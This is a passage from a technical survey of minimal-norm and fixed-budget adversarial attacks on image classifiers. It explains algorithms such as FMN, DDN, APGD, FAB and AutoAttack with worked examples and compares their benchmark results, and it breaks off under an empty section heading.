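PDPGD is also designed for norms that gradient descent handles badly, such as ℓ1. The gradient of the ℓ1 norm has the same size however small a pixel's change is, so ordinary steps jump back and forth across zero and rarely land on it. PDPGD takes a gradient step on the misclassification term only, then applies a proximal operator, which shrinks the perturbation in a way suited to the norm. For ℓ1, the operator moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets changes smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.05, changes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.03 become 0.45, −0.15 and 0. A variant for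 ℓ2, PDGD, uses ordinary gradient steps.

### A radius instead of a weight

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack that Rony and colleagues published in 2019, uses a radius ε instead of a weight. It places every new point exactly ε from the original, so the gradient determines only the direction. If the new point is misclassified, DDN multiplies the radius by 1 − γ, and otherwise by 1 + γ, where γ is a small number such as 0.05.

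Pintor and colleagues' Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the lead m at the current point and its gradient.
2. Set the new radius according to the rule below.
3. Move a distance α in the direction that lowers the lead fastest.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than the radius, project it back, then clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

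The rule for the radius is

$$\varepsilon_k=\begin{cases}\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p+\dfrac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_q} & \text{if no error has turned up yet,}\\[2mm] \varepsilon_{k-1}(1+\gamma_k) & \text{if this point is correct but an earlier one was not,}\\[1mm] \min\{\varepsilon_{k-1}(1-\gamma_k),\ \|\delta^\star\|_p\} & \text{if this point is misclassified.}\end{cases}$$

Here δ\* is the shortest successful perturbation so far. The first line estimates the distance to the boundary as if the boundary were flat, as FAB and DeepFool do. Once FMN has found a misclassified point, it stops using that estimate and only raises or lowers the radius slightly. Both α and γ shrink over the run, so the swings around the boundary become smaller.

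The curved boundary from the last section is a good test. The original point is (0.5, 0), the lead is 1 − z₁² − z₂, and the true ℓ2 minimum is 0.442. Suppose γ starts at 0.05, α starts at 1, and the run has 1,000 steps, so neither γ nor α changes noticeably at first.

| Step | Radius | Lead at the new point | Classifier | Shortest success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | −0.141 | wrong | 0.530 |
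| 2 | 0.504 | −0.122 | wrong | 0.504 |
| 3 | 0.479 | −0.075 | wrong | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.455 | −0.026 | wrong | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.432 | 0.020 | right | 0.455 |
| 6 | 0.454 | −0.024 | wrong | 0.454 |

FMN's first step reaches the same point as DeepFool's. FMN then reduces the radius by 5% at a time until the fifth step, when the radius becomes too small to contain any misclassified point. After six steps, the smallest distance at which it has found a misclassified point is about 3% above the minimum.

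The direction has improved too. The first perturbation changed both pixels equally, but the sixth changes the second pixel only 0.57 times as much as the first, which is almost the ratio at the nearest boundary point. Each step adds a unit of the current gradient to the perturbation, which turns it towards the gradient. At the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 the two are parallel, so adding the gradient there doesn't change the perturbation's direction.

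DDN also stretches short perturbations to the full radius, while FMN leaves them unchanged. According to Pintor and colleagues, this stretching hampers the search in other norms, especially sparse ones. DDN follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which can vanish when logits are large, while FMN follows the gradient of the lead.

FMN's advantage over FAB was clearest in ℓ1. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with the best settings chosen separately for each image, the median ℓ1 distance was 3.04 for FMN and 4.79 for FAB. In ℓ2 the medians were 0.61 and 0.66, and in ℓ∞ they were 0.032 and 0.033. On the MNIST network, using one setting for all images instead of choosing settings per image raised FAB's median ℓ1 distance from 3.08 to 225.7, but FMN's only from 2.95 to 4.18.

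### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimal-norm one

Running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly with different budgets is another way to search for the smallest perturbation. If PGD fails at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, the next run uses 6/255, and each further run halves the interval again. But each run starts from scratch and gets only a fraction of the available computation.

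APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, does the search in one run. It builds on Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD by Croce and Hein that checks its progress at set points and halves its step size if the loss has stopped improving. APGD-min keeps these updates but sets its radius as FMN does. It first estimates the radius by treating the boundary as flat, then shrinks it after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The step size is proportional to the radius. Whenever APGD-min halves the step size, it returns to the closest misclassified point it has found.

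### Counting pixels

The ℓ0 norm is the hardest for gradient methods because it counts changed pixels. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.5 to 0.01 leaves the count the same, so the norm's gradient is zero even though the pixel is closer to its original value.

The attack σ-zero (2024) replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all pixels. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 and a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. Gradient descent on this sum plus a misclassification term can therefore gradually remove the less useful changes. After every step, σ-zero sets all changes smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the image is misclassified and lowers it when it isn't, much as FMN adjusts its radius.

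### Scoring an attack when the minimum is unknown

An attack's average distance is hard to interpret on its own because the smallest possible distance is unknown. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each attack with the best result that any attack in a large pool achieved on the same image. Its optimality index turns this comparison into a score from 0 to 1.

Let d\*(x) be the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for image x. These distances give a robustness curve ρ\*, which is at least as low everywhere as the curve of any single attack. Let ε₀ be the budget at which ρ\* reaches zero, in other words the largest d\*(x) in the test set. If A_a is the area under attack a's robustness curve between 0 and ε₀, and A\* the area under ρ\*, the index is

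$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_*},$$

where ρ(0) is the classifier's accuracy without any attack. (Cinà and colleagues print ρ(ε₀) here, which would be zero for the pool's curve; Scionis and colleagues print ρ(0).) An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the pool's best on every image scores 1.

Take three images that the classifier initially gets right, and two attacks:

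| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Here ε₀ is 3. The area under each curve is the average distance, with anything above 3 counted as 3. The areas are 7/3 for A, 6.5/3 for B and 2 for the pool. The index is (3 − 7/3)/(3 − 2), or 0.67, for A and 0.83 for B. Attack A's index would be the same if its last distance were 40 instead of 4.

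### Which attacks come closest

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark kept the closest misclassified example found during the search, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one. It ran fixed-budget attacks ten times at different perturbation budgets, within the same limit on passes. The scores in the table are averages over the five CIFAR-10 networks.

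| Norm | Highest on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Highest on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, accordingly single out σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best.

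FAB isn't among the top five in any norm, but in ℓ2 much of this is due to one CIFAR-10 network, on which its best-scoring ℓ2 implementation reached only 1.2%. On the other four CIFAR-10 networks, the same implementation scored 96.9%, 86.1%, 97.4% and 95.6%, one to three points behind DDN. Its average on those four was 94.0%, second only to DDN's 95.3%. In ℓ1, FAB was further behind on the same four networks, with 74% to 90% against PDPGD's 91% to 97%.

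The fifth network uses a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts the scores nearby, which is a case of gradient masking. FAB still found errors for 98.2% of the images, but nearly all of them were about as far away as ε₀ or farther. FAB and DeepFool both scored about 1%, while DDN reached 83.2% and APGD more than 90%. FAB and DeepFool probably scored so low because they use the gradient to decide how far to move, and a misleading gradient can make them move very far.

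The Torchattacks version of FAB scored 50% on this network, but that score is hard to trust. The attack returned misclassified examples for only 34.6% of the images, about the share that the network gets wrong without any attack, so the formula should give a score near zero.

The limit on passes also puts FAB at a disadvantage. FAB used about 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes per image, which corresponds to 180 iterations with one backward pass for each of the nine wrong classes. DDN completed about 1,000 iterations. The benchmark didn't include the targeted version of FAB, which needs less computation.

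Averages also hide large differences between networks for other attacks. ALMA was first or tied for first in ℓ2 on two CIFAR-10 networks, with 98.9% and 98.4%, but scored only 62.5% and 37.6% on two others. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) reports a similar reversal in ℓ1. On an ImageNet transformer, FMN caused errors within a distance of 20 on 76.0% of images and APGD on 63.5%. On one CIFAR-100 network, with a limit of 4, APGD caused errors on 97.4% of images and FMN on 92.2%.

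Differences between implementations can be bigger still. On ImageNet in ℓ2, APGD scored 36.2% in its original code and 95.9% in another library. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while the library used a rescaled difference of logits. A score therefore applies to a specific implementation and its settings, not to the algorithm in general.

Scionis and colleagues used the same index in 2026 to divide 12,000 passes per image among several attacks. Their procedure repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack raised the combined score most per extra pass. σ-zero received 8,500 passes in ℓ0, APGD-min received 9,000 in ℓ1 and 7,500 in ℓ∞, and PDGD received 6,100 in ℓ2. DDN was available but received none, even though it had led the earlier ℓ2 ranking. A strong attack can add nothing to a combination if the others already find equally close errors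 on the same images. FAB was not in the pool.

### What an exact solver can confirm

The index compares an attack with the best of its pool, not with the true minimum. If a third attack were added to the small example above and found distances of 0.5, 1 and 3, the scores of A and B would fall from 0.67 and 0.83 to 0.44 and 0.56, although neither attack had changed. Without the third attack, readers could not tell from the scores that closer errors existed. A pool is at real risk of missing such errors when all its attacks follow gradients, since the same misleading gradient can make them all fail.

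An attack can also score high despite a large relative error. If one hard image sets ε₀ at 3 and the best distance for almost every other image is 0.1, an attack that needs twice that distance for those images would still score about 97%.

On a small ReLU network, an exact solver can find the true minimum without using gradients. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* describes the network with linear constraints and a variable s for each ReLU that is either 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU's input a can only lie between −1 and 2. Its output r has to satisfy

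$$r \ge 0,\quad r \ge a,\quad r \le 2s,\quad r \le a + (1-s).$$

The constraints force r to equal a when s is 1 and to be zero when s is 0. Once every s is fixed, the network is linear and the nearest error is easy to compute. The solver can discard a group of combinations of s values without trying each one, by proving that none contains an error closer than the best found so far.

If the solver finishes, it either confirms that an attack's distance is the minimum or produces a closer adversarial example. If it runs out of time, it still gives a lower bound on the minimum distance. Carlini and colleagues' verifier found closer adversarial examples than Carlini and Wagner's attack had, even though that attack would have had a perfect index if it were the only one in the pool.

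If the formula used exact distances instead of the smallest ones found by the pool of attacks, the index would measure the gap to the true minimum. But the number of combinations doubles with every ReLU that could be either on or off, and that verifier left more than half of its cases unfinished even on a very small network. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in AttackBench are far larger, so the pool's smallest distance is the only available reference for them.

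## Minimal-norm and fixed-budget attacks compared for strength

Minimal-norm and fixed-budget attacks would give the same robust accuracy at every ε if they searched perfectly. Let d\*(x) be the distance from image x to the nearest misclassified input. A perfect minimal-norm attack returns d\*(x), so x counts as robust at every ε below that distance. A perfect fixed-budget attack succeeds exactly when ε is at least d\*(x), so x counts as robust at the same values of ε.

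Every error an attack finds is real, but it can miss others. If one attack finds an error within ε and another doesn't, the second attack's search has failed, and the lower of two robust accuracies is always closer to the truth. The reason a search failed is harder to identify, because two attacks usually differ in their loss, step lengths and restarts as well as in the problem they solve.

### PGD step by step

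PGD starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. In ℓ∞, each iteration computes

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big[z_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(z_k,y)\big].$$

The gradient of the loss L shows which way to change each pixel, and the sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size α. The projection Π then cuts any change larger than ε back to ε and keeps pixel values between black and white. In ℓ2, PGD rescales the gradient to length α instead of taking signs, and the projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer.

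PGD does well on the curved boundary from the earlier sections. The original point is (0.5, 0), the gap is z₁² + z₂ − 1, and the true ℓ2 minimum is 0.442. With only two classes, the loss rises in the same direction as the gap. With a budget of 0.45 and a step size of a quarter of that, four steps take PGD to (0.848, 0.283), at a distance of 0.449, where the gap is 0.003 and the classifier is wrong. A fifth step would end at a distance of 0.560, so PGD shortens the perturbation to 0.45, and the gap rises to 0.009. After four iterations on the same example, FAB's shortest distance was 0.454, so an evaluation with FAB at a budget of 0.45 would still have counted the point as robust. PGD had the advantage of a budget chosen in advance. At 0.44 it would have found no adversarial example, and its failure would not have shown how far away the nearest error was.

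Mądry and colleagues had reason to think that PGD was close to the best possible attack using only gradients. They ran it in ℓ∞ from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended far apart but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They couldn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. PGD is still a standard test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used attack of this type.

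### FAB against PGD in 2020

FAB also uses only gradients, so its first large comparison with PGD tested that conjecture. Croce and Hein attacked nine networks. Each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet had one network with ordinary training, one adversarially trained in ℓ∞ and one adversarially trained in ℓ2. For each network and norm, they chose five budgets that spread robust accuracy between the network's ordinary accuracy and zero. This gave 135 cases, each with 500 or 1,000 images.

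On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein gave PGD and FAB 100 starts each. They ran PGD for 150 iterations per start and FAB for 100, which by their count gave both attacks the same number of passes through the network. They tried six step sizes for PGD and kept the one that worked best on average in each norm, but used the same FAB settings for every norm. On Restricted ImageNet, they used ten starts for the attacks, or five in ℓ1.

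| Dataset and norm | PGD, average robust accuracy | FAB, average robust accuracy | Cases where PGD was best | Cases where FAB was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 46.1% | 45.5% | 12 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 44.9% | 35.6% | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 49.5% | 29.5% | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 26.9% | 27.8% | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
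| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2 | 31.8% | 33.2% | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ1 | 40.6% | 38.1% | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

(Ties count for both attacks, and other attacks were best in some cases. Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack accounts for 13 of the ℓ1 cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10.)

FAB won clearly in ℓ1 and ℓ2 on the two smaller datasets, but much of its lead came from the MNIST network trained in ℓ∞. Without that network, the lead shrinks from 9.4 to 3.4 points in ℓ2 and from 20 to 12 points in ℓ1.

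FAB also took less time to cover all five budgets. On CIFAR-10 it needed 12,093 seconds, compared with 31,900 for PGD in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. PGD is faster for a single budget, which takes a fifth of its total time, or 6,380 seconds. FAB is slower for the same nominal number of passes, probably because the ordinary version needs a gradient for every class.

### The MNIST network trained in ℓ∞

At an ℓ2 budget of 2, this network's robust accuracy was 57.8% under PGD and 0.2% under FAB. More starts would hardly have closed the gap. Robust accuracy under PGD was 77.8% with one start and 67.0% with ten, while FAB reduced it to 15.6% with a single start.

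Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking, and point out that FAB uses only the gradient's direction, not its size. That can't be the whole explanation, because their ℓ2 version of PGD also rescales every gradient to a fixed length, so a small gradient stops PGD only if the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

A second likely cause is that PGD can't leave its budget. The network had learned to resist changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, so its gradients may be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes to a few pixels. An ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to change 16 pixels by 0.5 each, but PGD has to find the right pixels while staying within that distance of the original. FAB can jump far outside the budget, find an error there and move back along the boundary towards the original. Minimising the distance doesn't guarantee a strong attack, though. On the same test, DeepFool, which jumps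 to the boundary but stops there, left 91.6%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack left 64.4%. Croce, Rauber and Hein's Linear Region Attack (2019), a slower minimal-norm method, came much closer to FAB and left 3.2%.

PGD did better in ℓ∞, the norm the network was trained in. At a budget of 0.35 and with 100 starts, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 13.8% and FAB reduced it to 23.8%. PGD probably benefited from spending every iteration at exactly the radius being tested. If the smallest perturbation FAB finds for an image is 0.36, it counts as a failure at 0.35. With ten starts, the figures were 19.3% for PGD and 32.0% for FAB. Both attacks were still improving as starts were added, so the true robust accuracy may be well below 13.8%.

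The same advantage is smaller on Restricted ImageNet. FAB was never more than 2.0 points behind the best attack in ℓ∞ or 3.4 points in ℓ2, and restarts made little difference. For example, at a budget of 4/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained network to 45.4% and FAB reduced it to 47.4%, with either one start or ten. PGD's gradients seem to have been reliable here, so it could benefit fully from searching separately at each budget.

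### When the loss stops the search

On the CIFAR-10 network trained in ℓ∞, robust accuracy under PGD hardly changed as the budget grew, which is suspicious. When the ℓ2 budget rose from 1 to 1.25, robust accuracy fell from 33.8% to 33.2% under PGD, but from 21.4% to 11.2% under FAB. In ℓ1, it stayed between 32.8% and 33.9% under PGD as the budget rose from 12.5 to 20. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses differences between logits, reduced robust accuracy to 12.0% at the ℓ2 budget of 1.25, so PGD was missing adversarial examples within that budget.

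The cross-entropy loss can produce this pattern. With two classes, its gradient is the gradient of the score gap multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. If the correct class leads by 2, that probability is 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the lead to 20 and lowers the probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At a lead of 200, the probability is around 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

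This happened on the CIFAR-10 network with huge logits from the first section, where PGD left accuracy at 90.2% and FAB reduced it to 0.3%. Lengthening PGD's step from ε/10 to ε/2 changed nothing because PGD had no direction to step in. The longer step helped only after Croce and Hein scaled the logits down, and the two changes together lowered accuracy under PGD to 2.5%.

The rescaled-model test shows that PGD's first result was a failure of search. It does not show that minimal-norm attacks are stronger in general, because FAB differs from PGD in its use of logit differences as well as in its objective. Separating the effects of these two differences requires a fixed-budget attack with a better loss.

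### APGD and its losses

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD, the basis of APGD-min. APGD keeps the gradient step and projection of PGD. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ ball, and adds momentum, so each move is three quarters the new step and one quarter the previous move.

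At set checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. They get closer together, so the early search has longer to explore. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change at that checkpoint. After halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far.

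Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{f_y - \max_{l\neq y} f_l}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct digit scores 9, the runner-up 7 and the next digit 4, the DLR is −2/5. Multiplying all the scores by a million leaves it at −2/5, so huge logits can't flatten it. A targeted version uses the score of one chosen wrong class in the numerator and a slightly different denominator.

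The DLR also fixes a less obvious fault of the cross-entropy, which can be higher at a correctly classified point than at an error. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. If their probabilities are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the classifier is right and the cross-entropy is 1.02. If they are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.80. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy could therefore end at a correctly classified point and miss the error. The DLR avoids this because it is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

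On 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. With the cross-entropy loss, the PGD variant that most often performed best left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, and APGD, which adapts its step size, left 54.0%. Switching APGD to the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

The clearest comparison is on the network with huge logits. On what appears to be the same model, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left 89.5% robust accuracy, so adjusting the step size was almost useless. APGD with the targeted DLR loss and targeted FAB both left 0.0%, so the fixed-budget attack was just as strong when it used a suitable loss.

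### AutoAttack

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy makes one run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB also makes nine runs of 100 iterations, with the same targets.
4. Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) makes random changes within the budget and keeps those that help. It uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, and has 5,000 queries.

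AutoAttack is therefore not purely a fixed-budget method. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, bases its ranking on AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and uses it in its experiments.

The results below are robust accuracies for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They include results for a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang (2019) and one with the k-Winners-Take-All defence from the last section.

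| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Huge logits | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

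On Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network, accuracies under the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other, roughly as the conjecture predicted. On Wang and Zhang's network, the targeted DLR attack and FAB leave similar accuracy but find errors on partly different images, so combining them lowers accuracy further than either does alone. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB left accuracy at 79.3%, the same as without any attack, so it found no new errors within the budget. Square Attack did best there, presumably because misleading gradients can't affect it.

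Across 49 networks, FAB found a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported in 39 cases, and the targeted DLR attack did so in 45. The DLR attack was also more dependable, since it was always less than 12 points worse than the best attack in the ensemble, while FAB was once 59 points worse.

APGD's advantage over FAB depended on both attacks being targeted. Croce and Hein also compared the untargeted versions on 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, with five restarts each, and FAB beat APGD with the DLR loss on all 24. When both attacks used nine target classes, APGD was ahead on 19 networks, FAB was ahead on four, and they tied on one. Untargeted FAB already compares the distances to all the class boundaries at each iteration, so it had less to gain from targets. Because targeting reversed the order on most of the networks, these results are weak evidence about whether minimal-norm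 or fixed-budget attacks are stronger in general.

The equality at the start of this section doesn't apply to classifiers with a random component, because it assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. FAB returns points very close to the decision boundary, where a slight random variation can restore the correct label. A fixed-budget attack continues past the boundary. On three versions of one such classifier, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was between 62% and 67% under FAB and between 7% and 12% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss.

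### Minimal-norm ensembles in 2026

Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with the combinations of minimal-norm attacks from the last section, which they call ensembles. They used 17 networks to decide how to divide the queries (single forward or backward passes) among the attacks, then tested the ensembles on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The largest ensemble had 12,000 queries per image. The perturbation budgets were the usual 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

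| Norm | Ensemble lower than AutoAttack | Equal | Ensemble higher | Average advantage of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 4 | 8 | −0.2 points |

The ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ2, on ten in ℓ1 and on five in ℓ∞. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet network in ℓ2, where robust accuracy was 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The largest deficit in ℓ∞ was 0.9 points. Each test used 1,000 images, so 0.1 points is a single image, and on five of the eight ℓ∞ networks where the ensembles did worse, the difference was only one or two images. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks have little room to improve because researchers have concentrated on that norm.

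The comparison at a single budget somewhat favours AutoAttack, since Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles to do well over the whole robustness curve. But the ensembles usually had more computation. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it uses more queries on more robust networks. It takes about 200 queries per image if the first attack succeeds and roughly 9,700 if all four fail: 200 for the first APGD run, 1,800 for the targeted runs, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack. On the 13 test networks, AutoAttack's average per image ranged from 219 to 3,682 queries in ℓ1, from 372 to 7,006 in ℓ2 and from 192 to 6,691 in ℓ∞.

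In ℓ2, an ensemble with only 4,000 queries also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, and AutoAttack had used more than 5,800 on seven of them, so extra computation doesn't explain the result. In ℓ1, the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only two networks, and the 8,000-query ensemble did so on seven. The ℓ1 advantage therefore appeared only when the ensemble used at least twice as many queries as AutoAttack used on any network.

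The ensemble's 12,000 queries cover the whole robustness curve, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per network to approximate its curve, which would take 40,000 queries if each run took 4,000.

These results don't show how strong FAB is today, because it was not in the ensembles' pool and was tested only as part of AutoAttack. They also don't isolate the effect of minimising the distance, because APGD-min, an adapted fixed-budget attack, received most of the queries in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

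Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box attacks, which have full access to the network and follow its gradients. They warn that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients, and the k-Winners-Take-All result above shows how much an attack without gradients can add. Their estimate of the best possible attack also depends on which attacks are in the pool. Building the ensembles requires first running every attack on the 17 design networks, and the 12,000 queries don't include those runs.

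## Why the smallest perturbation can change the true class

A minimal-norm attack ends when the classifier's label for the image changes, and by then the label people would give it may have changed too. This depends on how far the original image is from the classifier's decision boundary and from the true class boundary.

### Two distances

Let x be an image that the classifier correctly labels y. Its distance to the decision boundary, d_f, is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label C. Its distance to the true class boundary, d_t, is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes people's label C\*:

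$$d_f(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta)\neq y\},\qquad d_t(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : C^*(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

A tie counts as a change for both d_f and d_t, as it does in FAB's version of the problem. Each model has its own d_f, but d_t is the same for all models because it depends only on human judgment. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines almost the same quantity as d_t, but counts only changes to another valid class. Here, d_t also counts smudging a digit until nobody can read it.

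If an attack returns a perturbation δ with norm below d_t, the perturbed input keeps its true class, because no input that close has a different one. If the norm is d_t or more, whether the true class changes also depends on the direction of δ, because only some directions lead across the true class boundary.

No successful perturbation can be shorter than d_f. If d_f is smaller than d_t, a perfect search returns an example that keeps its true class, although a poor search may return a perturbation longer than d_t. If d_f is at least d_t, even a perfect search may return an example whose true class has changed.

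A perfect classifier gives every input the same label people would, so its label can change only where theirs does. Without a cap on the distance, a minimal-norm attack continues until the label changes, so every example it returns is on or beyond the true class boundary. The attack reports each example as an error at some distance, even though the classifier has labeled it correctly.

If d_t is smaller than d_f, the classifier still gives the old label y to the nearest input with a new true class. A minimal-norm attack misses this error because the classifier's label has not changed. If people read that input as another digit, it is an invariance-based adversarial example, the kind that Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) set out to find in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change in their definition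 of these examples. Otherwise, any ordinary 8 that the classifier mistakes for a 3 would count as an invariance-based example for every 3 in the dataset.

### Three models and one input

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and its true class is the sign of x₁. For the input (1, 0.1), the true class is positive and d_t is 1. Three linear models predict the positive class when their score is above zero. The ℓ2 distance from this input to a model's decision boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For model P, that distance is 1.4/√17, or about 0.34.

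| Model | Score | Distance d_f | Nearest boundary point | True class there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x₁ + 4x₂ | 0.34 | (0.92, −0.23) | positive |
| Q | x₁ | 1.0 | (0, 0.1) | on the true boundary |
| R | x₁ + 0.5 | 1.5 | (−0.5, 0.1) | negative |

P relies heavily on x₂, which has nothing to do with the true class. The attack on P therefore changes mostly x₂, and the adversarial example keeps its true class. Q is the perfect model, so the attack on it ends exactly on the true boundary. R wrongly predicts the positive class whenever x₁ is between −0.5 and 0. The shortest path to R's decision boundary crosses this whole region and ends at x₁ = −0.5, beyond which R is right again.

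R has the largest d_f, although Q is the only model without errors. It makes more sense to rank the models by the distance to the nearest input each one misclassifies. That distance is 0.34 for P and 1.0 for R, and Q has no such input. But finding it requires knowing the true class of every input checked in the search.

Improving a model like P moves the attack's output towards the true boundary. If a developer lowers the weight on x₂ from 4 to 1 and then to 0.5, the distance to the model's boundary rises from 0.34 to 0.78 and then to 0.94. Over the same steps, x₁ at the nearest boundary point falls from 0.92 to 0.45 and then to 0.16.

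R's advantage over Q disappears when the test includes the other class. For the input (−1, 0.1), whose true class is negative, d_f is 1.0 for Q and 0.5 for R. The average d_f over the two inputs is 1.0 for both models, because moving a boundary away from one class moves it closer to the other.

Jacobsen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a synthetic task by Gilmer and colleagues (2018), where each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier ignores ten coordinates when it estimates a point's distance from the centre, but still classifies nearly all ordinary test points correctly.

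For a point on the outer sphere, an attacker can shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the other ten so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier assigns it to the inner one. For a point on the inner sphere, the attacker can enlarge only the ten ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes its true class but not the classifier's answer. Testing only for class-preserving errors would reveal none on the inner sphere, and testing only for invariance-based errors would reveal none on the outer sphere.

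### What a norm leaves out

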